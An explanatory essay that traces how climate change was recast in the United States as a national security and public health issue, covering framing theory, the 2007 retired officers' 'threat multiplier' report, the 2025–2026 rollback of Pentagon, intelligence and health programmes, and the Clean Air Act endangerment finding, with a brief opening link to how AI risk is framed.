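# Climate change recast as a security and health issue, and what that record suggests for AI risk

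## What does it mean to recast climate change as a security or health issue?

Climate change is the long-term warming of the planet, caused mainly by the greenhouse gases people emit when they burn coal, oil and gas. Governments can respond by cutting those emissions (mitigation) or by preparing for the floods, heat and failed harvests that warming brings (adaptation). Campaigners in the United States at first presented climate change mainly as an environmental issue. From about 2007, some advocates and officials argued that it endangers national security and public health, hoping to persuade people who had not responded to appeals about nature.

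Since 2023, people worried about advanced AI have begun to describe its risks in similar terms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, found that US government agencies were already writing about AI in terms of both threats and risks. People worried about AI can look to climate change for a record of what such messages achieved over nearly twenty years and several changes of government.

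### Frames and frame bridging

The sociologist Erving Goffman introduced "frames", now a standard term in the study of politics, in a 1974 book. He meant the "schemata of interpretation" with which people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" events (quoted in Benford and Snow, *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, 2000). In the 1980s the sociologist William Gamson applied the idea to policy disputes, using "frame" to mean a storyline that conveys what is at stake and why it matters. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet, who summarises Gamson's work in *Sciences, Publics, Politics* (2019), adds that people combine the storylines they meet in the news with their own experience and conversations, so a frame rarely settles anyone's opinion by itself.

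Chong and Druckman (2007), in *A Theory of Framing and Opinion Formation in Competitive Elite Environments*, give an example of framing. Politicians and newspapers can present the same Ku Klux Klan rally as a question of free speech or public safety. Someone who thinks first of speech may want the city to allow the rally, while someone who thinks first of safety may not.

Reframing an issue means presenting it through a different frame. This is separate from taking a different position, because opponents can share a frame. Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, points out that many conservatives had used the economic frame to oppose climate policy by citing its costs, while environmentalists were trying to use the same frame to support it by citing clean energy jobs.

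A frame also tends to suggest a remedy. Benford and Snow divide framing into a diagnosis of what is wrong and who is to blame, a proposed solution, and a call to act. They cite research suggesting that the diagnosis narrows the range of solutions that seem reasonable. Someone who sees climate change as a pollution problem will ask polluters to emit less, while someone who sees it as a cause of disorder abroad might just as readily ask for a stronger border or better-protected naval bases, neither of which reduces emissions.

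The study of how movements use frames to recruit goes back to *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986), which drew on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. One of the four methods it identified was frame bridging, which Benford and Snow define as linking "ideologically congruent but structurally unconnected frames" about a problem. This means that someone connects two groups that hold compatible views but have no ties to each other.

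West German activists framed their cause in broad terms when they campaigned against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in the late 1980s. Gerhards and Rucht, in *Mesomobilization Contexts*, analysed the leaflets from this campaign and another of the period, and found in each an overarching story about imperialism or hegemonic power that many groups could fit their own concerns into. The campaign against the World Bank and the IMF linked up with peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups.

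Those groups presumably leaned the same way already. American climate advocates had a harder job, since many of the people they hoped to reach doubted that the problem existed. In the 1986 scheme, their effort looks more like frame extension, in which a movement broadens its message to include things it presumes other people care about, such as the strength of the armed forces or a child's asthma. Frame bridging in a wider sense means linking a movement's cause to another group's existing concerns to win its support, and that includes this effort too. The strict definition is still useful because it requires the two sets of beliefs to be compatible to begin with, which climate advocates could not take for granted.

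Who makes the argument also matters. Benford and Snow describe how peace groups recruited former members of the defence establishment, including Admiral Eugene Carroll, to speak at rallies and press conferences because their past careers made the movement's claims more credible. Climate campaigners later turned to retired generals and doctors for much the same reason.

### The 2007 case for a new message

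By the mid-2000s Americans were increasingly divided by party over warming. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose from 34% in 1997 to 59% in 2008, while the share of Democrats fell from 23% to 18% (Discover, 2008).

Pew Research Center's January 2007 survey of 1,708 Americans also found the parties divided, even on whether the earth was getting warmer. In its April 2008 survey, 84% of Democrats said there was evidence of rising temperatures, against 49% of Republicans, and the Republican figure had dropped 13 points in fifteen months. Among Republicans, 69% of moderates and liberals saw evidence of warming, compared with 43% of conservatives. Analysts at Gallup (2008) suggested that sceptical Republican leaders had influenced their voters, which is plausible, though polls of this kind cannot establish who influenced whom.

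By then, opponents of climate policy relied on two counter-frames, or competing ways of presenting the issue. They argued that the science was uncertain and that action would unfairly burden the American economy. Nisbet traces this strategy in part to the Republican consultant Frank Luntz, who recommended both arguments in a memo for lobbyists and members of Congress and considered the economic one the "emotional home run". Many environmentalists responded by warning of catastrophe. The makers of Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* put a hurricane-shaped plume of smoke on its poster and promised audiences "the most terrifying film you will ever see".

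Nisbet thought warnings of catastrophe had worsened the partisan divide over climate change. Scientists are much more certain that human activity warms the planet than about the size of any particular impact, so critics could point to the vivid predictions and dismiss the whole subject as liberal alarmism. People who took the predictions seriously but heard nothing about what they could do might well become fatalistic.

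In *Framing Science* (2007), a short essay in the journal *Science*, Nisbet and the journalist Chris Mooney argue that most people have neither the time nor the motivation to weigh rival arguments. People instead filter information through their values, including party and religion, and choose news outlets that match their outlook. Explaining the technical details is therefore not enough to win the public over, as many scientists believed it would be. If science alone moved opinion, disagreement should have shrunk as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, grew more confident with each report. Instead, even among the college-educated, 23% of Republicans attributed warming to human activity, compared with 75% of Democrats.

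They advised scientists to emphasize, without misrepresenting anything, the aspects of an issue that connect with what a given audience already values. They expected some readers to find this "too Orwellian" and replied that opponents would twist the facts whether or not scientists stuck to them. Their examples for climate change were an appeal to religious duty, which a coalition of evangelical leaders had taken up; the business opportunity in new technology; and public anger at the Bush administration for interfering with climate scientists. Their examples did not include security or health.

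Nisbet added health two years later. Experts had begun to stress it early in the decade, and he saw several advantages. People already know and fear asthma, heat stroke and infectious disease. A health message also shifts attention from harm in the remote Arctic to harm in the audience's own city, and it gives local television stations a story. Security had a different appeal, which one can infer from Nisbet's remark about war metaphors. He observes that Americans divide when the target of a declared "war" is a group at home, as in the supposed war on Christmas, but unite against an outside danger, so a threat to the whole nation might appeal to both parties.

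The idea that recasting climate change could overcome the political divide was still an untested hypothesis when the 2007 essay came out. Nisbet acknowledged this in 2019, by which time he had become sceptical of the idea himself.

### Security as a special kind of frame

Describing an issue as a security matter can persuade people that it is a security threat justifying exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain this process, called securitization, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the theory's founding text.

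Securitization begins when someone with standing, such as a president or a general, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something precious. Theorists call the precious thing the "referent object", and traditionally it has been the state. The declaration succeeds only if an audience, perhaps a parliament or the voters, accepts it. The speaker then gains licence to step outside ordinary politics, for instance by acting in secret or setting aside the usual rules. The danger does not have to be real for this to happen. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that successful securitization shows only that the portrayal was persuasive.

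Many scholars distrust the process for that reason. Critics associate it with stronger executive power, suspended rights, secrecy, state violence and a weaker rule of law, as the law professor Craig Martin notes in *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022). Some legal scholars have nonetheless proposed that the United States treat climate change as a national emergency, which would give the president more powers. Martin thinks a security frame is useful because it helps a problem get money and attention, but he wants it to cover humanity as a whole. He argues that when governments think in terms of national security, they treat one another as the threat and put adaptation at home ahead of mitigation, although only joint mitigation can deal with the cause.

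Much official talk about climate and security does not meet the 1998 definition. An intelligence assessment that lists drought among the causes of unrest identifies a danger, but it doesn't suspend any rules. Later scholars account for such cases by distinguishing the language of threat from the language of risk. In the version that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt, officials who speak of a threat name a direct danger to survival and claim exceptional powers, while officials who speak of risk describe conditions that could lead to harm and propose precautions and greater resilience. The best-known climate phrase of this kind is "threat multiplier", which a group of retired American generals and admirals used in a 2007 report to say that climate change worsens existing causes of instability. It fits the language of risk better because it doesn't name an enemy or call for emergency measures.

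### Messages, agency documents and laws

The same claim about health or security serves a different purpose in an advertisement, a Pentagon strategy and a regulation.

In advertisements and speeches, campaigners recast climate change as a security or health issue to persuade voters to care more about it or to support a policy. Researchers can test whether this works by showing different messages to different people. The message has to compete with what opponents are saying at the time, and its effect fades when supporters stop repeating it.

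Agency documents have a smaller audience. Officials write them for planners, budget staff and commanders, most of whom need no persuading but need to know what to plan for. Martin cites a 2019 US Department of Defense report on how a changing climate affects the department, a 2016 paper by the National Intelligence Council, which advises the leaders of the US intelligence agencies, and a 2018 British defence ministry study of global trends. The Pentagon's report appeared during Donald Trump's first presidency, so a leader's hostility to climate policy does not always reach planning papers straight away. Still, a new secretary can usually drop the language from the next edition without anyone's permission.

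Law is harder to undo because it creates duties. In its 2009 endangerment finding, the US Environmental Protection Agency determined that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and federal emission rules rested on that determination. An agency wrote this text too, but it had legal effect because the Clean Air Act attached obligations to it. To remove a law, opponents have to pass a repeal through Congress or complete a formal rulemaking and defend the result in court.

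Success in one of these places is weak evidence of success in the others. A health message might fail to persuade most voters while a legal finding about health forces carmakers to build cleaner engines.

### Durability, partisan capture and policy payoff

Whether the security and health frames worked depends on what the people using them wanted to achieve. Success can be tested in three ways, and a frame can pass one test while failing another.

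Durability is whether a frame, and the programmes and laws built on it, survive a change of government. To count as durable, a frame must go through at least one handover to the party that did not sponsor it, and officials must still be applying the rule, funding the programme or using the argument afterwards. Wording that stays on file after the funding has stopped does not count, and neither does a long run under presidents who support the frame, because that doesn't test whether it would survive opposition.

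Partisan capture happens when people come to associate an argument meant for both parties with only one of them, or when the other side uses it for its own purposes. A frame avoids capture if politicians from both parties use it to support the same aim, and if the party gap among voters is narrower when climate change is presented this way than when it is presented as an environmental issue. The second kind of capture is easier to overlook because the language still sounds bipartisan. Nisbet describes how, from about 2004, political leaders presented dependence on foreign oil as a national security problem, and the case for nuclear power as a route to energy independence revived. Climate advocates might have welcomed that, since reactors emit little carbon, but worry about foreign oil is an equally good argument for drilling more oil at home.

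A frame's policy payoff is the laws, rules, money and institutions that can be traced to it. A mention of security in a bill's preamble is weak evidence, since officials may only have relabelled something they already meant to do. Stronger evidence would be legislators rejecting a measure when it was presented as environmental policy and then voting for it as defence policy, or a statute that makes harm to health the legal trigger for action. The kind of policy also matters. If Martin is right about national security, that argument should win funding for sea walls and hardened bases more readily than for emissions cuts.

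## How did climate change become a security issue, and what is left of it?

American officials linked climate change to security well before 2007. Time traces the connection to research at the Naval War College in the 1980s and to President George H. W. Bush, who acknowledged the threat in August 1991. The Pentagon drew up its first climate strategy in 1998, according to *Pentagon retreats from climate fight even as heat and storms slam troops*, a 2025 investigation by the non-profit newsroom Floodlight. The subject got much more attention in Washington after a group of retired officers took it up.

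### The retired officers' report

In September 2006 CNA, a research organisation best known for its work for the US Navy, asked eleven retired three- and four-star officers to study what climate change would mean for American security. General Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff, chaired this Military Advisory Board. Sherri Goodman, who had overseen environmental security at the Pentagon under President Clinton, directed the study. CNA's staff wrote the report under the board's direction, and it came out on 16 April 2007 (EPOnline, *Report Calls Global Warming 'Serious National Security Threat'*, 2007).

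According to a CNA presentation, the staff also framed the questions. The officers listened to scientists, intelligence officials and business leaders, visited Britain, and then gave their views on how warming would affect each region. Sullivan (2007), in *Testimony Before the U.S. House of Representatives Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight*, described the task as learning as much as they could "in a relatively short period". The officers vouched for the security implications of other people's science, which their careers qualified them to do.

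They looked 30 to 40 years ahead, which is about how long the armed forces take to develop a new capability. CNA's summary of the report gives four findings:

1. Projected climate change poses a serious threat to American national security, through drought, flooding, rising seas, extreme weather and the spread of disease.
2. It is a "threat multiplier" that will make many poor and fragile countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East less stable still.
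3. It will add to tensions even in stable regions. The United States and Europe may face pressure to admit more migrants, and disasters like Hurricane Katrina may make further demands on an already stretched military.
4. Climate change, national security and dependence on foreign energy are linked problems, so technology that saves energy helps with all of them.

The second finding depends on a chain of events. Warming reduces harvests and clean water in countries where many people already struggle to meet basic needs. Some of them move in search of resources, and weak governments fail to meet the demands of those who stay. Internal conflict and extremism then become more likely, and American forces may have to help restore order. Factors other than climate also affect each step, such as how poor the country is or how well its government works.

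Critics of earlier writing on climate and security complained of environmental determinism, the idea that drought or heat causes wars by itself, whatever people and governments do. *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security*, by the political scientist Josh Busby (2020), describes the phrase as shorthand for avoiding that charge. The word "multiplier" was useful because anyone who used it was acknowledging that other causes were at work.

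The officers did not always keep to this when speaking in public. The Wilson Center's *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* describes a discussion in May 2007 at which retired General Charles Wald said that prolonged drought in Darfur had sparked the conflict there by pushing farmers onto land that herders traditionally used. An explanation based only on drought and land leaves out the Sudanese government, which armed militias against the rebels.

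The report also responded to the argument that the science was too uncertain to act on, noting that military planners rarely have certainty and prepare for bad outcomes anyway. "When we plan, we look at the extremes of operations," retired General Paul Kern said at the same event. A sceptic could doubt the forecasts and still accept that a prudent commander would prepare for them.

The board made five recommendations. It wanted the government to build climate change into its national security and defence strategies, do more internationally to stabilise the climate, and help poorer countries cope with the effects. It also wanted the Pentagon to improve combat power by using energy more efficiently, and to assess the risk to its bases over the next 30 to 40 years. Only the call to stabilise the climate was aimed directly at the cause of warming, so from the start the military case was mostly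 a case for preparing, with emissions cuts as a welcome side effect of saving fuel.

The first recommendation soon led to legislation. Senators John Warner, a Virginia Republican, and Hillary Clinton, a New York Democrat, sponsored a requirement that the Pentagon consider climate change in its next strategies and its next major review. The requirement became part of the defence act for 2008, so officials had to write about the subject even if the generals had not persuaded them.

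### The phrase spreads through government, 2008 to 2020

The intelligence agencies came first, with a classified assessment in 2008 of what climate change would mean for national security up to 2030. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw it, gave Congress the main conclusions. He thought climate change alone was unlikely to make any state fail in that period, but expected it to worsen existing problems such as poverty, social tension and weak institutions. He didn't sound like a campaigner, but he was making the same argument as the retired officers had.

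The Pentagon reached a similar position in its 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, the study of forces and strategy that it then produced every four years. The review called climate change an "accelerant of instability or conflict" but said it does not cause conflict on its own. The Pentagon also expected more requests for help after disasters at home and abroad. President Obama's 2010 National Security Strategy, the document in which each president sets out the country's security priorities, also covered climate change.

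In 2010 the intelligence community asked the National Research Council how good the evidence was for treating climate change as a security issue. The resulting study, *Climate and Social Stress* (2013), reviewed the main government and think-tank reports and found broad agreement that climate change affects security indirectly, through food, water, health and migration. Security experts wrote most of these reports after consulting scientists, and they usually did not explain in detail how they had reached their judgements or how confident they were. They expected more instability within countries and perhaps more internal conflict, but did not forecast more wars between states.

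Some writers went further. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, predicted in 2011 that the effects of climate change on water, energy and farming would make it "a central driver of conflict". In a 2014 update, according to Climate Diplomacy, CNA's board argued that climate impacts were already catalysts for conflict in vulnerable regions. The 2007 board had mostly described the future. Claims about current wars are easier to check, and critics can dispute them country by country.

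The Pentagon itself adopted the language of threat multipliers in its 2014 defence review. Obama's 2015 National Security Strategy listed climate change among the top strategic risks to American interests, alongside terrorist attacks and the spread of nuclear weapons. By then, the intelligence agencies' yearly threat assessment for Congress also regularly covered climate change.

The treatment of climate change as a security issue was first seriously tested in 2017, when Donald Trump, who had called climate change a hoax, became US president. His National Security Strategy of December 2017 no longer listed climate change as a threat. But James Mattis, his first defence secretary, called it a challenge requiring a "whole-of-government response", and other senior defence officials still treated it as a threat multiplier, according to Scientific American's *Hegseth Orders Elimination of Climate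 Defense Planning*. Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, also kept climate change in his threat assessments.

In their 2019 assessment, US intelligence agencies expected climate change and environmental damage to fuel competition for resources, economic distress and social discontent, and warned that storms, droughts and rising seas were "threatening infrastructure, health, and water and food security". Erin Sikorsky (2026) writes in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change* that in the same year Trump tried and failed to give William Happer, a physicist who rejects mainstream climate science, the power to censor such analysis from within the National Security Council. Sikorsky directs the Center for Climate and Security, a research group that promotes this work, so she has a stake in the story, but the 2019 text, which she quotes at length,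 supports her account.

This record suggests that the framing of climate change as a security issue lasted through Trump's first term mainly because the people running the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies chose to keep it, and that a president could end it by appointing people who agreed with him.

In January 2020, while the phrase "threat multiplier" was still in favour, Busby argued for moving on from it. He thought it had got people to recognise a link between climate and security in 2007, but that research had since advanced and descriptions of the risks and remedies had to advance too. A planner who hears that climate change multiplies threats does not learn which threats it worsens, in which countries, or by how much, and so has little idea where to spend money. The phrase works best on people who have never considered the connection, and by 2020 few people in Western defence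 ministries were in that position.

In *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"*, Goodman and Baudu accept that people now debate the term, but credit it with shaping how officials discuss climate change. Goodman led the board that coined the term, which may influence their assessment.

### A bigger claim under Biden

Joe Biden's officials described the threat in stronger terms. Lloyd Austin, his defence secretary, said in 2021 that climate change was "an existential threat to our nation's security". That October the administration published a report on climate migration, in which officials warned that China and Russia could gain influence by helping countries that the West neglected (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. must act to protect climate migrants, government report says*, 2021). In his 2022 National Security Strategy, Biden described climate change as the greatest problem that countries share,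 and potentially an existential one (Washington Times, *All about Trump's revised National Security Strategy*, 2025).

In terms of securitization theory, this was a shift from describing climate change as a risk to describing it as a threat. The theory associates threat language with exceptional measures, but these did not follow. Biden never declared a national emergency over climate change and instead asked Congress for money. For the 2024 budget year, the Pentagon requested $5 billion for climate initiatives, including protecting bases against extreme weather and finding ways to use less fuel on the battlefield.

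Biden's Pentagon also set out to cut its own greenhouse gas emissions. The Department of Defense's *Climate Adaptation Plan 2024–2027* (2024), which Austin introduced, committed the department to this as well as to adapting to warming, with a goal of net-zero bases and vehicle fleets. The retired officers of 2007 had wanted to save fuel for the sake of combat power, but the plan treated cutting emissions as a goal in itself.

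Some insiders thought this was a mistake. Bret Strogen, an energy adviser to the Army in Trump's first term, argued that the military should prepare for floods and drought but that cutting emissions was not its job. Scientific American's *Pentagon Starts Purging Climate Change Measures* reported his view that adding climate goals to programmes that had never had them may have needlessly made those programmes a target. John Conger, a senior Pentagon official under Obama, summed up the narrower approach as "missions and not emissions". It is hard to know whether that approach would have helped, because Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in 2025, targeted studies of unrest in Africa as well as plans for cleaner ships.

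Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, told the House Intelligence Committee in 2021 that agencies had been looking at climate change for decades under presidents of both parties, and that it had become "increasingly accepted as something that is part of the national security landscape" (quoted in HSToday's *Climate Change Creating 'Mix of Direct and Indirect Threats,' Says Intelligence Assessment*). The record up to that point supported her, but her successor dropped the subject within four years of her testimony.

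### What the second Trump administration removed

Most of the cuts came in March 2025. Early that month the Pentagon announced that it was cancelling 91 studies on climate and other topics, saving $30 million. Several examined whether global warming would destabilise parts of Africa, while others dealt with extremism and disinformation. Sikorsky's centre and Virginia Tech lost $2 million for research on how rising seas and extreme weather could cause unrest in the Philippines, Guam and Japan, a region where American strategists expect to compete with China.

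The savings were trivial. Tom Ellison, the centre's deputy director, pointed out that the Pentagon spends $30 million about every 20 minutes, which is correct for a yearly budget of $850 billion. Hegseth gave another reason on social media, writing that his department "does not do climate change crap".

On 17 March he followed this with a memo that banned spending on climate planning and ordered a review to remove references to climate change from mission statements and planning documents. He called such considerations "unrelated to the Department's mission". That week he also announced $800 million in cuts to spending he considered wasteful, perhaps $100 million of it for climate-related work.

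Eight days after the memo, on 25 March, the intelligence agencies published a threat assessment that, for the first time in more than a decade, did not mention climate change. Senators asked Tulsi Gabbard, the new Director of National Intelligence, to explain. She said she had concentrated on "the most extreme and critical direct threats" and did not recall telling anyone to avoid the subject.

Gabbard's word "direct" exposes a weakness in the 2007 argument. A threat multiplier is by definition an indirect danger, so the phrase that protected the officers from the charge of determinism also gave her a respectable reason to leave climate change out. The time horizon matters too, because the officers looked decades ahead, while the agencies now concentrate on the coming year. Still, her test does not fully explain the omission, because her predecessors had reported to the same committees for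 over a decade and included climate change each time.

She also gutted the National Intelligence Council office that covered climate and the environment, according to Sikorsky, and accused it of pursuing a "political agenda". The cuts matter more than the omission of climate change from the assessment. A new director can quickly put the topic back into the next one, but needs analysts to do the work first, and those who leave take years of experience with them.

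The budget request for 2026 proposed to cut a further $1.6 billion in climate spending. Floodlight traced $6 million of this to a grant for reducing emissions from Navy ships, but could not establish where most of the rest would come from. The request was a proposal to Congress, so it is better evidence of what the administration wanted than of what the armed forces lost. The Pentagon meanwhile shut down an online portal that supplied commanders with climate data, and the climate plans of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Coast Guard disappeared from public websites.

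The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) came last, dated November and released in December. In it, Trump rejected "the disastrous 'climate change' and 'Net Zero' ideologies" and said that they threatened the United States. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation's *White House National Security Plan Slams Climate Change Policies* counted 63 mentions of climate in Biden's 2022 strategy and one in Trump's.

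The passage belongs to a section on "energy dominance" in oil, gas, coal and nuclear power, which Trump made a top strategic priority. In 2007 the retired officers had presented dependence on foreign energy as a reason to act on climate change. The White House kept the security argument for energy independence and used it to promote fossil fuels, which is the second kind of partisan capture described earlier. (Why the break between the parties was so sharp is the subject of a later section.)

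### What survived under another name

Hegseth's memo still allowed the armed forces to protect bases against extreme weather, assess how weather affects operations, reduce weather-related risks and carry out environmental assessments. Much of what the Pentagon had called climate adaptation falls under these exceptions.

He could hardly have banned it, because extreme weather damages bases and harms troops. In 2018 Hurricane Michael damaged more than 600 buildings at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, and the Air Force spent nearly $5 billion on repairs and on making the base more resistant to storms. Typhoon Mawar hit Andersen Air Force Base in Guam in 2023, at a cost of nearly $10 billion. Troops suffered more than 2,800 heat-related illnesses in 2024, and in August 2025 a heat wave made American and South Korean forces postpone half of their field exercises. In 2019, during Trump's first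 term, the Army set up a centre at Fort Benning in Georgia to prevent and treat such illness. The case for it didn't depend on any theory linking climate to conflict, since soldiers were dying from heat there every few years.

The White House strategy includes the same practical aim. Trump wants "a resilient national infrastructure that can withstand natural disasters", which any of his recent predecessors could have put in a climate plan.

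In September 2026 Hegseth announced a programme called FORTRESS, under which most American bases must be able to run for 90 days without outside supplies. Cook (2026), in *What is FORTRESS?*, lists its five pillars, which include energy independence and hardened installations, and explains the plan by citing attacks on power stations in Ukraine, sabotage in Europe and the disruption of oil supplies by the war with Iran. A base with its own power supply can also keep running after a hurricane, so climate planners may get something they wanted. The effect on emissions depends on how the bases generate their power, and the programme's stated purpose does not favour solar panels over diesel. The cost and timetable are still unclear.

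Will Rogers, a climate adviser to the Army under Biden, thinks the change of name matters even if the work goes on. The military designs its buildings to last 50 years, and an engineer who is allowed to plan for weather but not for a changing climate may end up building for the storms of the past. Conger warned that the memo is so vague that officials could use it to cancel useful programmes with no connection to emissions. Both men served presidents who promoted climate planning, but the engineering point holds regardless of their politics, because the cost of a sea wall depends on how high the designer expects the sea to be.

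The intelligence agencies kept even less. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) again left climate change out of its threat assessment in March 2026. The closest it came was a sentence in the migration section predicting that extreme weather would "continue to indirectly drive migration" by damaging the economies and food supplies of poor countries, particularly in Central America. The third finding of the 2007 report made the same prediction but named climate change as the cause. The 2007 report used it to argue for stabilising the climate and helping poorer countries adapt, while the 2026 assessment put it under border security.

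In the Arctic section, which is odder still, the agencies wrote that China was planning for shipping lanes to "become more accessible" but never explained that the ice is melting. In their 2023 assessment, they had warned that competition over the newly opened waters would increase the risk of miscalculation. The 2026 text still covers the rivalry, but a reader couldn't estimate from it how quickly the region will change.

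### What survived abroad

Margaret Beckett, Britain's Labour foreign secretary, took the security argument to the United Nations in April 2007, the same month that CNA published its report. She used Britain's turn in the chair of the Security Council to hold its first debate on climate change. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, so a place on its agenda signals that a problem is serious. Beckett said, however, that "bombs and bullets" would not solve climate change.

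Several developing countries doubted that the Security Council should deal with climate change. Their objection is a practical version of scholars' worry about securitization. All countries take part in the UN's climate negotiations, whereas the Council has fifteen members, five of them with a veto. If the subject moved there, the states that had emitted most would gain power over those that had emitted least.

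The Council never settled the question. It did recognise the effects of climate change in resolutions on particular conflicts, starting with one on the Lake Chad region in 2017. In December 2021, after fourteen years of debate, Ireland and Niger proposed a general resolution that would have made climate risk a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. Twelve members voted for it, India voted against and China abstained, but Russia's veto blocked it.

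NATO went further on paper. Its leaders agreed a climate and security action plan in June 2021, and in the alliance's main strategy document of 2022 all thirty member governments described climate change as a "crisis and threat multiplier". But NATO decides by consensus, so one large member can keep a subject out of its declarations. When the leaders met in The Hague in June 2025, with Trump back in office, their short declaration dealt mainly with military spending and left climate change out. They did not revise the 2022 document.

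Britain has the longest record among European states of treating climate change as a security issue. A Labour government began the Security Council debates, the defence ministry included climate change in its 2018 study of global trends under the Conservatives, and in 2026 another Labour government published a national security assessment of the loss of biodiversity and ecosystems. National Sustainability News' *The role of climate as 1 in 67 people displaced* quotes the assessment's forecast that the damage would lead to conflict, migration and more competition between states for resources. The assessment covers nature as a whole rather than climate alone, but its reasoning is the same as in the 2007 report. The British approach has now survived two changes of governing party.

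Sikorsky would like more governments to do the same, since many of them used to rely on American analysis. Germany has published an intelligence assessment of climate risk. Australia has done one but not released it.

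## How did climate change become a health issue, and what is left of it?

Doctors and lawyers both brought the term "public health" into the American climate debate, and the lawyers got much further, with little help from the doctors. Doctors and medical journals used the term to persuade governments and the public that warming makes people ill. Lawyers used it because the Clean Air Act obliges the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit air pollution that endangers "public health or welfare".

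### The medical campaign

The World Health Organization (WHO) devoted its World Health Day in April 2008 to climate change, and its member states passed a resolution on the subject the next month. In May 2009 the British medical journal *The Lancet* published *Managing the Health Effects of Climate Change*, the report of a commission it had formed with University College London. Anthony Costello, a specialist in child health, led the commission. The report opened by calling climate change the biggest global health threat of the 21st century.

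The doctors covered disease, food, water, housing, extreme weather and migration. Much of this also appears in the retired officers' 2007 report, but the doctors wanted to know how many people would fall ill or die.

Calling climate change the "biggest" health threat was a bold claim. In 2014 the WHO estimated that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. Tobacco already kills more than seven million people a year. The WHO left river floods, water shortages and war out of its estimate, so the real toll could be much higher, but nobody has a good way to predict those deaths.

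A second *Lancet* commission, in 2015, changed the emphasis by arguing that tackling climate change could be the greatest global health opportunity of the century, because a city that burns less coal also has less soot in its air. Unlike most of the retired officers' case, this was an argument for cutting emissions. It also avoided the old difficulty that one country pays for emissions cuts while the whole world shares the benefit. People near a closed coal plant breathe cleaner air whether or not other countries close theirs.

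The second commission led to the Lancet Countdown, a research group that has published a yearly report since 2017. The group tracks several dozen indicators, such as exposure to heat waves and how well the climate suits mosquitoes that carry disease. In their 2025 report, the researchers estimated that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year in the decade to 2021, and that the death rate from heat was 23% higher than in the 1990s. The 546,000 includes people whom heat would have killed even without climate change, so it isn't directly comparable to the WHO's 250,000, which counts only additional deaths.

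American medical societies also formed a consortium on climate and health in March 2017, two months after Trump first took office. In September 2021 the editors of more than 200 health journals published the same editorial, urging governments to limit warming to 1.5°C.

The UN climate conference in Dubai held the first official health day at any such conference on 3 December 2023. By then 123 countries had endorsed a declaration on climate and health. They acknowledged that cutting emissions is good for health, but mostly promised to prepare hospitals and health services for a warmer climate. The declaration is not binding and does not mention fossil fuels, although health workers' organisations had asked governments to phase them out. As with the security argument, governments found it easier to agree on adaptation than on cutting emissions.

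### Federal health programmes in 2025 and 2026

In Washington, the medical argument led to a few small programmes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, had run a climate programme since 2009 that helped states and cities plan for heat waves and other hazards. Under Biden, the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, started an initiative on climate and health. The health department opened an Office of Climate Change and Health Equity in 2021, but Congress never gave it a budget of its own.

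Officials dismantled much of this in the first months of Trump's second term. The health department closed the office. In March 2025 ProPublica reported that the National Institutes of Health would stop funding new research on the health effects of climate change. On 1 April the department laid off the staff of the CDC's climate programme, along with colleagues who worked on asthma and lead poisoning. In June it called back several hundred CDC employees, including some from environmental health.

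Nobody had to repeal a law to end these programmes. Like the Pentagon's climate studies, they depended on yearly budgets and on the goodwill of whoever ran the department, and both ended in the same few months.

The campaign continued abroad, and in May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a global action plan on climate change and health. The United States, long the WHO's largest funder, formally left in January 2026, so the WHO has less money for all its work, including its work on climate.

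### How the Clean Air Act created a duty to regulate

Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act covers new cars and trucks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the EPA must answer two questions about a pollutant: whether the air pollution can reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare, and whether emissions from these vehicles cause or contribute to it. If the head of the agency answers yes to both, the agency must set standards, though it has some freedom in answering the questions and in choosing how strict to be.

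Congress wrote "health or welfare", so harm to either is enough. The Act defines welfare broadly to include effects on weather and climate.

Nineteen organisations petitioned the EPA on 20 October 1999 to apply this section to greenhouse gases. They could cite the agency's general counsel, who had written the year before that carbon dioxide was an air pollutant "within EPA's scope of authority to regulate". The agency refused in August 2003, under President George W. Bush, citing a new general counsel memo that took the opposite view. Massachusetts, eleven other states and several of the petitioners sued.

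The Supreme Court decided *Massachusetts v. EPA* on 2 April 2007, by five votes to four. The majority held that carbon dioxide easily fits the Clean Air Act's definition of an air pollutant, which covers any physical or chemical substance that "is emitted into or otherwise enters the ambient air". It also held that the EPA could not decline to act just because it preferred a different climate policy. The agency had to judge from the science whether greenhouse gases endanger health or welfare, or explain why the science was too uncertain to tell.

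CNA published the retired officers' report two weeks after this ruling, but the two events were unrelated. Massachusetts had the right to sue because rising seas were taking its coastline, and the case did not depend on harm to anyone's health.

President Obama's EPA made the endangerment finding on 7 December 2009. In the first part, the agency found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health in four ways:

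- Heat waves kill people, and warming should increase the number of deaths.
- Higher temperatures worsen ozone pollution in some regions.
- Some diseases that people catch from food and water are likely to spread.
- More extreme weather brings more deaths, injuries, infections and stress-related illness.

The agency also found harm to welfare in six areas, including farming, water supplies and coasts.

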